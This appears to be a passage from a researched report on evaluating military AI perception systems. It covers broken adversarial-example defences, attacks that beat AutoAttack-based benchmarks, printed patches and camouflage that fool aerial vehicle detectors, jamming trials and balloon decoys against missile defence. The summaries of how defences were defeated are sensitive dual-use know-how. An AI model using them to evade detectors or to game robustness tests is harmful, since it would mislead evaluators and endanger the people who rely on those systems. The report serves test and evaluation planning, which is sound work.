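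| Athalye and colleagues | Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Athalye and colleagues | PixelDefend, which "purifies" the picture | 46% | 9% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Ensemble of deliberately diverse models | 48.4% | 0% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Mixup inference, which blends in other pictures | about 57% | 43.9% |

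These counts don't measure what share of all defences would fail. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen to illustrate different ideas, and broke all of them at least partly. The nine from 2018 are closer to a fair sample, because Athalye and colleagues took from one conference the papers that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access but offered no proof. Seven of those nine defences relied on the same flaw. The reasons the original evaluations went wrong are more useful for planning a military test than the counts are.

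**Weak attacks and easy data.** Designers had mostly tested the ten detection methods against simple attacks. One detector caught 99% of those. Against a stronger attack, it caught only 81% and also flagged 28% of untouched pictures, even though that attack was not designed to evade it. Many designers had also relied on images of handwritten digits. One detector worked on these because their margins are almost always pure black and the standard attacks left faint marks there. On CIFAR-10, where the margins contain scenery, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and altered pictures. This is a failure of construct validity, because the detector had measured a quirk of the digit images.

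The detector that Carlini and Wagner found hardest to beat runs the network many times with random parts switched off and flags a picture if the answers vary. The first attack they designed for it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered digits. They worked out why, changed the quantity that their program minimised, and got past the detector 98% of the time. The changes to the pictures had to be larger than for any other defence in the paper, but on CIFAR-10 people still couldn't see them. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported a partly successful defence.

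Most of the 2018 defences disrupted the calculation attackers use to find altered pictures that fool the model, but such pictures still existed. One defence, thermometer encoding, converts each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. A tiny change in brightness usually alters none of these, so the calculation shows no effect from any change. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding to work out the direction of each step in the search, and the search worked again. Another defence resizes pictures at random. Its designers had considered an attack that took account of every possible resizing, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Averaging over a random sample of resizings was enough to defeat the defence.

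Adversarial training held up best of the defences. Engineers attack the model during training and teach it the right answers for the altered pictures. This kept 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Thermometer encoding's designers reported 80% when they combined it with adversarial training, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, less than adversarial training kept on its own, so adding the encoding had made the model easier to fool.

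The designers' own results included a warning sign. Pictures altered to fool a different model cut the accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access left it at 80%. More information should never make an attacker weaker, so the full-access attack must have been faulty. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of a faulty attack, such as failing on some pictures even when the size of the change is unlimited, or missing errors that random guessing finds.

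By 2020 nearly all designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues found that these attacks were badly chosen or badly run. For the ensemble of diverse models, the designers had stopped the attack after only ten steps. Tripling the size of each step cut the ensemble's accuracy under attack from 48% to 26%. Taking 50 steps cut it to 20%, and taking 250 cut it to 10%, after which more steps didn't help. Three repeats from different starting points brought accuracy down to 7%. A different kind of attack brought it to 5%, and repeating that attack brought it to zero.

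Littlewood and colleagues wanted to measure security by the attacker's effort, and this sequence comes close to doing so. The 48.4% score was correct for an attacker who made very little effort. With mixup inference, accuracy fell only to 43.9%, but the same model without the defence scored 42.5%, so the defence added about one point, compared with the fifteen or so its designers had reported.

One team's attack program left out a standard step that keeps each change the same size, and the defence also used the faulty code. Tramèr and colleagues thought the designers of another defence "seemed to have done everything right" and expected it to resist them, but their attacks still cut its robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. All the designers acknowledged that the new attacks worked, except for one team that didn't reply.

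### Standard attacks and the defences that get around them

Having everyone use the same strong attack is an obvious remedy if designers test their own defences badly. AutoAttack combines several attacks and needs no tuning, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank models. RobustBench's maintainers also accept stronger or adaptive attacks on the listed models, because no fixed attack can suit every defence.

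*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined a defence that gives the model a spare "dummy" class for every real one. For CIFAR-10, the model then has twenty possible answers, including "truck" and "dummy truck", and the defence counts both as "truck". The defence's designers train the model to sort altered pictures of trucks into the dummy class. AutoAttack pushes the model towards any answer other than "truck", and the easiest one to reach is "dummy truck", which the defence still counts as correct. The defence had a robust accuracy of 58.61% under AutoAttack.

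Yu and colleagues designed an attack that pushes the image away from both answers at once, and robust accuracy fell to 29.52%. A simpler version of their attack reduced accuracy more in three steps than AutoAttack did in 4,900. Across three variants of the defence and two image datasets, the drop ranged from about 10 to 29 percentage points. Any designer who optimises against a known test can produce this sort of result without intending to cheat, and so can a contractor who knows which attack the acceptance test will use.

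The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) supported shared evaluation tools through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. They include Armory, a test bed for running attacks and defences under the same conditions, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of ready-made attacks and defences. Shared code prevents mistakes like the missing step and lets a second team repeat a test exactly. Someone still has to work out which attack suits a new defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate this, but AI agents that write and debug their own code may have changed this since.

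Military testing already includes laboratory attacks. At a 2022 workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023), Jane Pinelis of the Pentagon's AI office described four kinds of laboratory test for a model. The last, resilience, covers adversarial action and the model's ability to diagnose an attack and recover from it.

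Designers of newer defences test them more seriously. *ATAC* (2025), which presents a defence for CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text, includes two attacks built specifically against that defence, with access to all its settings. This is much better practice than in 2017, though the defence's designers also built the attacks, as in most of the cases that Tramèr and colleagues overturned. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up in tests, but it becomes harder to apply as models grow, lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and protects poorly against kinds of change not used in training. In the paper's assessment, no current defence is at once practical for large models, provable, and robust against the relevant range of attacks.

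### Would an enemy have this much access?

In nearly all these studies, the attacker has access to the model. The National Academies committee that advised the US Air Force in 2023 found that existing research mostly considers attacks needing "unimpeded access to an underlying AI model", and thought such attacks were unlikely to be practical against systems with ordinary military protections. It also found that benchmark datasets are inadequate for simulating operational attacks, and that defences built for known attacks are not effective against novel ones.

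The finding about benchmarks seems clearly right. A CIFAR-10 truck fills most of a tiny picture, and the attacker edits the image file after the picture is taken. A real truck's crew can only change the scene in front of the camera, with paint or printed patches, and must do so before they know the drone's distance or angle. However, they aren't limited to changing each pixel by 8 levels out of 255. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 could therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic as a forecast for the truck detector, and we can't tell which from the figure alone. The finding about novel attacks has also held up well, since the dummy-class defence failed in this way three years later.

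The finding about access is more debatable. The main objection, which the committee itself raised, is that attacks can transfer. An enemy who can't get the target model can build a substitute, alter pictures until they fool it, and hope the same pictures fool the target.

How often an attack built on one model fools another depends heavily on the conditions. Carlini and Wagner divided a set of handwritten digits in half, trained one model on each half, and altered pictures to fool the first. These pictures also fooled the second model 98% of the time. But the conditions favoured the attacker, because both models had the same design, their training data came from the same source, and the experiment set no fixed limit on the size of the change. On average, the changes were about two and a half times as large as an attacker with the target model itself would have needed.

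Transfer attacks succeed less often under tighter conditions. Tramèr and colleagues report that the best ones typically succeed less than half the time, and warn that two networks of the same design can still differ greatly inside. The altered pictures that reduced thermometer encoding's accuracy to 67% also came from another model, so transfer attacks and ordinary mistakes together caused errors on a third of the pictures.

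A low transfer rate limits what testers can learn from transfer attacks. If the best available transfer attack fools models on 40% of pictures, every model will have a measured robust accuracy of about 60%, including models that a direct attack would reduce to zero. A tester who uses only transfer attacks therefore can't refute a designer's claim of 50% robust accuracy.

Unlike the laboratory attackers, the enemy facing the truck detector can photograph its own trucks as often as it likes and train a substitute model on the pictures. It can also make changes two or three times larger if necessary, as long as the truck can still drive. But it doesn't know the detector's design or its other training data, and a paint scheme that fools the substitute on a screen may not fool the detector from the air. If the enemy captures a drone and copies its model, the white-box results apply to every drone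 that carries the same model.

The committee suggested considering "battle reserve" models, which a force could keep out of ordinary service so that the enemy can't study them. However, an attack on the model in service may well transfer to the reserve model if engineers train both on the same pictures. Testers can measure this by attacking the model in service and running the altered pictures through the reserve.

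### What a failed attack is worth

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to find only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. A successful attack proves that the model fails on the altered pictures, because anyone can run them through it and see the wrong answers. A failed attack shows only that one search, with a given level of access and effort, found no picture that fools the model, and such a picture may still exist.

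Testers who run several attacks should count a picture as safe only if every attack fails on it, as Athalye and colleagues recommend. Suppose one attack fools the truck detector on 30% of pictures and another fools it on a different 30%. Accuracy is 70% under each attack, so the average is also 70%. But an enemy with both methods would use whichever works on each picture, reducing accuracy to 40%.

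A failed attack is better evidence for a defence when there are good reasons to think a stronger attack would also fail. Tramèr and colleagues cut one defence's accuracy from 55% to 37% and doubted that anyone could push it much lower. The defence was simple and showed no sign of obstructing the attack's search, and doubling the number of steps and starting from ten different points lowered accuracy by only one more point. They added that their judgement was still empirical. Confidence in a defence can also grow over time if capable people keep trying to break it. Researchers have tested adversarial training with adaptive attacks since 2018, and it still works, though only partly and only against the kinds of image change used in training.

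A buyer can more safely use these results to reject a detector than to accept one. Suppose a red team with full access changes pictures of trucks within an agreed limit, and the detector still finds 70% of the trucks. If the commander needs 80% under those conditions, the buyer can reject the detector without testing other attacks. If the commander needs only 60%, the buyer still can't accept it on this evidence alone, because another attack might lower the detection rate further. The buyer should ask who designed the attack, whether they knew how the defence worked, and whether accuracy was still falling when they stopped.

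## Physical trials with paint, patches and decoys

A change to a real truck, unlike an edit to an image file, has to work despite the limits of printing or painting and the effects of light, weather, distance and the camera. To test how well it works, researchers print a patch, which is a pattern that a program has designed to fool a detector, then fix it to a real object and photograph it. Such trials need vehicles, staff and permission to fly. *VFACamou* (2026), which studies camouflage against drones, notes that most research still uses flat images and neglects real-world complications.

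### What a pattern loses on its way to the detector

A camera captures less detail from farther away because each pixel covers more ground, and the camera averages out any detail smaller than a pixel. Suppose each pixel in the truck detector's picture covers 5 centimetres of ground. A truck 6 metres long then spans 120 pixels, and a printed panel 2 metres wide spans 40. If the drone climbs to four times the height without zooming in, the truck spans 30 pixels and the panel 10. The detector may still recognise the truck from its outline, but a panel 10 pixels wide can't show much of its pattern.

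Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this effect in computer-rendered pictures of vehicles with a patch on top, mainly against a model that labels each pixel as vehicle or not. Seen from almost directly above, the patch succeeded in 69% of pictures from 19 to 30 metres up, but in under 4% from 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, success fell from 29% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees, where a flat roof looks like a thin strip. Success varied less with time of day, from 11% to 17%.

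Patches also work less well when they have to fool a detector in many pictures. When Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate patch for each of 24 pictures, every patch succeeded. A single patch that had to work for every vehicle, height and position succeeded on 42% of the same pictures. Success on one photograph is therefore weak evidence that one paint scheme would work for a whole convoy. The choice of model matters even more. Across six models that label pixels, average success rates for the same patches ranged from under 2% to 78%.

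### From pasted patches to printed ones

*Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) proposed patches as camouflage for aircraft, which are hard to hide under nets. The team digitally pasted patches onto planes in about 850 overhead images and scored a standard detector by average precision, which combines the share of planes found with the share of detections that are correct. Untouched images scored 100% because the team used the detector's own output on them as the correct answers. A large patch cut the score to 5.6%, but random noise of the same size cut it to 52.3%, so about half the loss came from covering part of the plane. A smaller patch cut the score to 37.8%, compared with 94.0% for noise. The team expected printed patches to work similarly on real aircraft but had not tested any.

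In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues printed adversarial patches and put them on or around three real cars. They filmed the cars from a tenth-floor balcony 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. They had full access to the detector. According to their table of results, the patches cut the detector's average confidence that a car was present by between 25% and 80%, depending on the car and the conditions.

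These figures are cuts in the detector's score, not detection rates. If the detector normally gives a car a score of 0.9 and marks anything above 0.5, it still marks the car after a 25% cut, which leaves the score at about 0.68, but misses it after an 80% cut, which leaves the score at 0.18.

Strips on the ground around a car worked better than a roof patch in digital tests, but worse outdoors. In digital tests on the street scene, the strips lowered confidence by 81% and the roof patch by 71%. On the real street, with two cars parked in the sun, the roof patches lowered confidence by more than 70% on both cars, while the strips lowered it by 57% on one and 25% on the other. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, suggest that strips work only when they are placed precisely, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. They report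 the same reversal, but their outdoor figures come from Du and colleagues, so this is not a second trial.

The sample was also small. The 4,699 frames of patched cars on the street amount to about three minutes of video at 25 frames a second, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the sample size for a claim about cars in general is three. Du and colleagues also compared patched cars only with bare ones outdoors. In their digital tests, a random pattern on the roof lowered confidence by 29% on the street and 51% in the car park, so part of the outdoor effect may come from covering the roof with anything. The outdoor tests covered only sun and shade, and in the digital street test, simulated weather reduced the roof patch's effect from 71% to 62%.

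Shrestha and colleagues also tested printed patches on two die-cast model vehicles. They took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the patch, at distances scaled to represent a drone's height. The patch never succeeded in the 21 pairs that fell within the range of heights they had simulated. From this they calculated an upper limit of 13.3% on its success rate, which doesn't rule out the 12.1% they had found in simulation.

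That limit is probably too low. The 21 pairs came from only seven poses, and if results from the same pose tend to match, the effective sample size is closer to 7 and the limit rises to about 35%. The patch succeeded once, at a scaled height below the simulated range. Shrestha and colleagues warn against citing their limit for full-size vehicles outdoors.

Other studies use scale models too. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) uses 1:24 scale cars for its real-world tests. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100% success with camouflage projected onto 3D-printed cars 18 centimetres long. These tests include a real lens and real light, but they leave out the haze, vibration and full-size surfaces that a drone's camera would encounter.

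### RAND's case that such attacks are impractical

Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, studied whether an enemy could use these attacks in operations (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*). They fixed printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet as it drove through foliage and high desert. They designed the patches with full knowledge of the three detectors. Digital versions had cut detection rates almost to zero, but the printed patches confused the detectors at about 100 feet (30 metres) and stopped working above that. Even at 100 feet, the examples in the study show detectors marking the Jeep as two objects instead of one, which a drone operator would be unlikely to count as a miss. The detectors also had trouble without patches. None had a category for Jeeps,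 and one often labelled the Jeep a building.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects posed less risk to US military systems than academic research implied, but some of their reasons are stronger than others.

The argument about patch size is strong when the camera is far away. For surveillance aircraft at long range, they estimated that a patch might have to be as big as a football field. They also thought it infeasible for a moving vehicle to carry a useful patch on its roof. But two of the cars that Du and colleagues filmed from 40 metres (about 130 feet) carried roof patches while moving, and the detector's confidence fell by 66% and 71%. Both results can be right, because the trials used different cameras, patches and detectors, and a patch's effect depends on how many pixels it fills. So 100 feet is not a general limit, and the argument is less reassuring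 for a small drone closing in on a truck than for an aircraft many kilometres away.

RAND's own evidence weakens its claim that attackers need a lot of knowledge. In a digital test on CIFAR-10 pictures, an attack with full knowledge cut a classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8%. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data still cut it to 18%, although Zhang and colleagues thought the uniformity of the pictures might have helped the attacker. They also tried keeping models in reserve, much like the "battle reserve" the National Academies committee suggested. When they split the training data among three models, each was weaker than a model trained on all the data, and accuracy under the same attack fell to between 10% and 12%.

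Zhang and colleagues also argued that video would defeat even a patch that worked on 99% of frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector would find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for software to track it. They add in a note that this assumes uncorrelated errors, which is unlikely for neighbouring frames. In the extreme case, where a patch works or fails for a whole pass of the drone, the detector would miss the vehicle throughout 99 passes in 100. False alarms also make tracking harder, because at a false-alarm rate of 2% software couldn't simply trust one detection in 100 frames.

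The claim that cruder methods are often cheaper and more effective has held up best. In RAND's test of a program that identifies speakers by voice, a sophisticated attack lowered accuracy from 82% to 70%, while ordinary static lowered it to 56%. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly describes cyber attacks on an AI system as often more practical than mathematical ones for someone with access. Testers therefore have to cover crude methods too. Zhang and colleagues studied only ways of hiding an object and left decoys to future work, so their conclusion doesn't apply to a dummy truck. Du and colleagues and Shrestha and colleagues didn't test dummies in their trials either.

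### Heat and radar

Infrared cameras record heat, so a patch must change how warm an object looks to fool them. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports that cold patches on pedestrians defeated infrared detection in 93% of physical tests. *AdvDyn* (2026), which also used people as targets, reports success rates of 94% indoors, 82% in a field and 53% in urban settings, where background heat interfered with the patches. Neither result transfers directly to trucks, which have hot engines and exhausts.

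Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes collected along a flight path. Metal reflectors can add false echoes to the image, but this doesn't show how a target-recognition program will respond to them. According to *SAIPAS* (2025), every adversarial attack on these programs, including the paper's own, had so far been demonstrated only in simulation.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated reflectors. When they added one to each vehicle, the detector's average precision fell from 57% to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random had no measurable effect. Retraining restored the score to 56%, but only for the kind of reflector in the new training pictures.

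### Does a second sensor make deception harder?

A truck that a camera misses may still show up on radar or in infrared, so combining sensors should make deception harder. Zhang and colleagues recommended this because they thought attacks worked against only one type of sensor at a time. They ran no trial of combined sensors, and later work has weakened this part of their case the most. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes 2021 work in which Cao and colleagues used 3D-printed objects to evade every detector they tested that combined a camera with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It also describes a 2024 study in which Li and colleagues attacked camera, lidar and radar with a single object. *CDUPatch* (2025) reports that one patch hid a real car from detectors that use visible and infrared pictures together, from several angles and against several backgrounds,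 though its effect varied with physical conditions.

A second sensor also adds little if the software hardly uses it. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five systems that combine a camera with radar, using recorded road data and digitally altering one sensor's data at a time. Moderately blurring or distorting the camera image badly degraded performance, even though the radar data were intact. Disturbing the radar data did much less harm, which Zhou and colleagues attribute partly to the systems' heavy reliance on the camera.

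Sensors can fail together even when nobody is trying to fool them. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car with cameras, radar and lidar killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Zhang and colleagues, drawing on the official investigation, write that two of the three types of sensor failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote among them would have failed. The software also reclassified her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds, and each time discarded the record of her earlier movement.

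The benefit of a second sensor depends on how often both sensors miss the same trucks. Suppose the crews have disguised their trucks, the camera finds 40% of them, the radar finds 70%, and the drone marks a truck if either sensor does. If the failures are independent, both sensors miss 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of the trucks, and the drone finds 82%. If the camera misses every truck that the radar misses, the drone finds 70%, the same as with radar alone. If no truck escapes both sensors, the drone finds them all. Testing each sensor separately would give the same 40% and 70% in all three cases, so testers have to run both sensors on the same disguised trucks at the same time.

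The drone could instead mark a truck only when both sensors agree. A plywood dummy that fools the camera but not the radar then raises no false alarm. But crews can now hide a truck by defeating either sensor, and with the same figures the drone finds at most 40% of the trucks, or 28% if the sensors fail independently. Depending on the rule for combining them, the same two sensors can resist dummies well and hiding badly, or the reverse, so testers need to score them under the rule the drone will use in service.

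### DARPA's SABER programme

In January 2025 DARPA announced Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a programme to build a red team, a group that tries to defeat its own side's systems in tests. According to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*, the team will assess autonomous air and ground systems that could enter service within one to three years.

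DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists the test systems as a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The red team must consider effects on several sensors, and DARPA will give it different amounts of information about the systems to see how much this helps its attacks. The team may also combine physical objects with cyber attacks. Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told DARPA that researchers had not fully explored how an enemy could combine different attacks to cause real harm.

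DARPA says the attacks in the research literature "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks they pose to battlefield systems are largely unknown. It doesn't appear to have published any results from its SABER program yet, and the public evidence still comes mostly from small trials and simulations.

### How far one trial can be generalised

The studies differ a great deal in what they put in front of a real sensor:

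| Study | Object | How the researchers applied the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Three full-size cars | Printed patches |
| Zhang and colleagues, camera trial | One full-size Jeep | Printed patches |
| *CDUPatch* | Full-size car | Physical patch |
| *AdvDyn* and *Thermal Topology Collapse* | People | Physical patches |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Rendered vehicles; two die-cast models | Digital patches; printed patches |
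| *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* | 3D-printed model cars | Projected camouflage |
| Adhikari and colleagues | Aircraft in existing images | Digital patches |
| Zhou and colleagues | Recorded road scenes | Digital changes to sensor data |
| Zhang and colleagues, radar test | Vehicles in existing radar images | Simulated reflectors |

Even with a full-size object, a result at one site may not hold at another. In the trial by Du and colleagues, a roof patch on the white car in sunlight lowered the detector's confidence by about 72% on the street but only 25% in the car park. The height, camera and patch all differed between the two sites, so we can't tell which of them caused the difference.

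Filming for longer at one site doesn't solve this. If a patch fails at each of ten randomly chosen sites, it could still work at up to about 26% of sites, according to the formula for a run without failure. Crews will also use the patch where it works best rather than at random sites.

A physical limit measured at one site is more likely to hold at others than a success rate is. If a pattern works only through fine detail, it will stop working anywhere once the camera can no longer resolve that detail. Testers can find the pixel size at which this happens and check it at a few other sites. To measure a success rate that applies more widely, they need to vary the truck, site, height and angle, and to include bare trucks and trucks with a plain panel of the same size as the pattern. Five trucks filmed briefly at each of five sites would support a broader claim than 5,000 frames of one truck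 in one car park.

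## Simulations, flight tests and exercises in which one's own side plays the enemy

Testers can't get the enemy to take part in a test, so they use threat surrogates, which are equipment, software or people that stand in for the enemy. A surrogate may be a computer model of a jammer, a balloon released next to a dummy warhead, or a squad of Marines with orders to sneak past a camera. The test measures how the system performs against the surrogate. Whether the result also holds against the enemy depends on how alike the two are, and the enemy has good reason to hide what testers would need to know.

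### What a validated simulation covers

Suppose engineers write a simulation that predicts how often the truck detector finds trucks under nets. To validate it, they run field trials and compare the results:

| Distance | Simulation | Field trial with 100 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 500 metres | 80% | 78% |
| 1 kilometre | 70% | 71% |
| 2 kilometres | 45% | 43% |

The engineers could reasonably use this simulation to predict the detection rate at 1.5 kilometres, with the same nets in the same season. They have no evidence yet that it works at 4 kilometres or in snow. Even within the tested range, the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because with 100 trucks at each distance the trial results have a sampling error of 8 to 10 percentage points either way. A simulation that was wrong by 5 points could easily have passed. Reducing the sampling error to 2 points at 500 metres would take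 about 1,650 trucks.

The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires engineers to state the range of conditions over which they will validate a simulation, because it may be valid under some conditions and not others. They must not validate it with the data they used to build it. They must also estimate both random error, which shrinks as the number of trials grows, and systematic error, which does not.

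An authority has to accredit a simulation, which means accepting it for a particular use, before testers can officially use its results in place of live data. If live data are missing, engineers can validate the simulation's parts separately, ask experts to review it, or extrapolate from physical laws. According to the manual, the lack of live data may still prevent accreditation in some cases.

Engineers can extrapolate from physical laws to predict some things without a trial, such as using geometry to work out how many pixels a truck fills at 4 kilometres, but they can't predict this way whether the crews will use nets, build dummies or drive only at night.

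If the enemy has kept a tactic secret, testers have nothing to compare their simulation of it with. The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) tells testers to represent the enemy's most likely and most dangerous "validated courses of action". This sensibly stops them from inventing any enemy they like, but a tactic that intelligence officers have never seen is unlikely to have been validated, however dangerous it is.

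Even known threats often lack good models. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who oversees the testing of major weapons, reports in *Test and Evaluation Resources* that recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that the intelligence community had validated. Rival powers also develop weapons faster than the Pentagon can build and validate detailed models of them.

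### Assumptions inside the simulator

Suppose a developer has too few photographs of dummy trucks and uses a graphics program to make 100,000 artificial ones, but the artists make the dummies slightly smoother than real plywood. A detector trained on these pictures could learn that smooth trucks are dummies. It could then sort 95% of the test pictures correctly if the same program made them, but it might do no better than chance on real dummies made of weathered plywood. This would be the same mistake as that of the earlier detector that relied on the black margins of handwritten digits.

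Making a million more pictures with the same program wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would all have the same flaw. Testers could learn more from a few real dummies, or from pictures that a second team made with different software. If the detector scores much lower on the second team's pictures, its performance probably depends on choices that one of the teams made.

Models of jammers also depend on their designers' choices. In the simplest model, the receiver gives a correct position when the jammer is off and none when it is on. In the Flamborough Head trial, the dangerous false positions appeared when the jamming was about as strong as the satellite signal. A simulation using the simplest model could not produce them, however many times it ran. A more detailed model might include signal strength but still assume that the jammer stays in one place and transmits steady noise, although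 a real operator can move it, pulse it or alternate noise with false signals.

A simulator with doubtful assumptions can still help testers find failures. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) describes DeepTest, a method that alters pictures in realistic ways, for instance in brightness, contrast or rotation, and searches for combinations that are hard for the model. If the truck detector fails in one simulated scene in 10,000, a thousand random scenes have only about a 10% chance of including a failure. A search that keeps moving towards scenes where the detector gives the truck a lower score may find a failure in far fewer scenes.

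Testers can then recreate the scene on a range with a real truck. If the detector misses it there too, they have found a weakness in the detector, whether or not anyone had validated the simulator. If the detector finds the truck, they have probably found a mistake in the simulator. The share of failures in such a search does not estimate the failure rate in the field, because the program looked for bad conditions on purpose. A search that finds no failures is evidence only about the tricks that the simulator can represent.

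### Jamming on a test range

Live trials with real jammers would avoid some of these assumptions, but the jamming can spread beyond the test range and disrupt airliners, ships and telephone networks, which use the same satellite signals as military drones. In the United States, interfering with authorised radio signals is generally illegal, and the armed forces have to coordinate their satellite-jamming tests with civil authorities, including the Federal Aviation Administration. Unlike a wartime enemy, testers therefore have to limit where, when and how strongly they jam, and be ready to stop if an aircraft gets into difficulty.

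Testers can partly get round the limit on power by placing a weak jammer close to the drone. In open space, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so the signal from a 1-watt jammer 1 kilometre away is as strong as that from a 100-watt jammer 10 kilometres away. But a drone flying past may stay within reach of the distant jammer for ten times as long. The distant jammer can also affect a whole group of drones at once, which matters if they navigate by comparing positions with each other.

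Engineers can also feed artificial signals into the receiver through a cable, at any strength and without interfering with anyone else's equipment. But the cable bypasses the antenna, so the test misses the protection some antennas provide by rejecting signals from the jammer's direction. A test in a shielded chamber includes the antenna, but the drone can't fly a mission there.

Secrecy also restricts live tests, because others can record a new jamming signal when a force transmits it in the open. DOT&E lists safety, security, cost and logistics as constraints on live testing. It asks for more jammers of more kinds, a realistic density of signals, and movable vehicle shells with the camouflage and decoys that enemy crews typically use. Other surrogates also don't fully reproduce the threat, such as the US Navy's supersonic target drone, which can't yet fly the evasive manoeuvres of the anti-ship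 missiles it represents.

### Twenty-five years of argument about balloons

The longest public dispute about surrogates concerns US defences against long-range missiles. Such a missile releases its warhead above the atmosphere, and the warhead then coasts for most of its flight. There is no air to slow a light balloon at that height, so a balloon released with the warhead follows the same path. The US system launches an interceptor carrying a "kill vehicle", which finds the warhead with infrared sensors and destroys it by colliding with it. If balloons surround the warhead, the kill vehicle has to distinguish it from them.

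In *Countermeasures* (2000), Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues argued that the planned system would fail against simple decoys. The eleven physicists and engineers worked with the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning organisation, and a research programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One of their main examples was "anti-simulation", in which the attacker disguises the warhead as a decoy. The attacker puts the warhead in a metal-coated balloon and releases it among many empty ones. A balloon's temperature in sunlight depends on its coating, so the attacker can also vary the coatings to give each balloon a different temperature. Even perfect temperature measurements may then fail to identify the balloon that holds the warhead.

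Sessler and colleagues reviewed earlier tests with decoys and found that none had posed this problem:

| Test | Objects accompanying the dummy warhead | What the defence knew beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Two balloons on tethers | Which of the three objects to hit, from their positions | Hit |
| March 1992 | One balloon | The infrared appearance of the warhead and the balloon | Missed by several metres |
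| June 1997 | Eight objects, including balloons | The expected appearance of the warhead | Flew past as planned; accounts differ on whether the sensor picked the warhead |
| October 1999 | One balloon and the carrier that released the warhead | That the warhead would be the smallest and dimmest object | Hit |
| January 2000 | The same kinds of object | The same | Missed, reportedly because infrared sensors failed |

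In the 1999 test, the kill vehicle at first failed to find the warhead but detected the balloon, and apparently identified it at once as the wrong object. Sessler and colleagues compared such tests to telling someone that the warhead is red and the decoys are blue, then asking them to point to the warhead. The tests were a necessary step in development, but they showed only that the sensor could recognise a difference specified in advance.

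Brigadier General William Nance, who managed the Pentagon's programme, defended the objects in the 1999 test as "more than representative" of the decoys a hostile state might use. A manager at Boeing, a contractor, said they were at least as challenging as the projected threat. These claims are hard to accept for one balloon that looked nothing like the warhead. According to Sessler and colleagues, DOT&E's report for 1999 gave a better defence. It conceded that the targets might not represent real decoys, but attributed much of this to a lack of information about the threat.

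The agency in charge of the programme, by then called the Missile Defense Agency, also pointed to its success in the endgame, the last moments when the kill vehicle steers into its target. *An Assessment of the Missile Defense Agency's "Endgame Success" Argument* (Lewis and Gronlund, 2002) examines this claim. Hitting an object in space at such speeds is a real achievement that many people doubted was possible before the tests, but it doesn't show that the vehicle can tell a warhead from a decoy balloon.

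One objection to *Countermeasures* is that it assumes any country able to build a nuclear-armed long-range missile can easily build good decoys too, and so sets no upper limit on the attacker's skill. US intelligence estimated in 1999 that countermeasures would be available to such states, which gives the assumption some support, but decoys don't always work. Sessler and colleagues themselves noted that these states might not flight-test their decoys, partly because they lack the radars to observe them. An attacker who relies on ground tests would struggle to confirm that its decoys work in flight, and some of its balloons may tear or fail to inflate. The objection therefore weakens the prediction that the defence would fail, but it isn't evidence that the defence would work.

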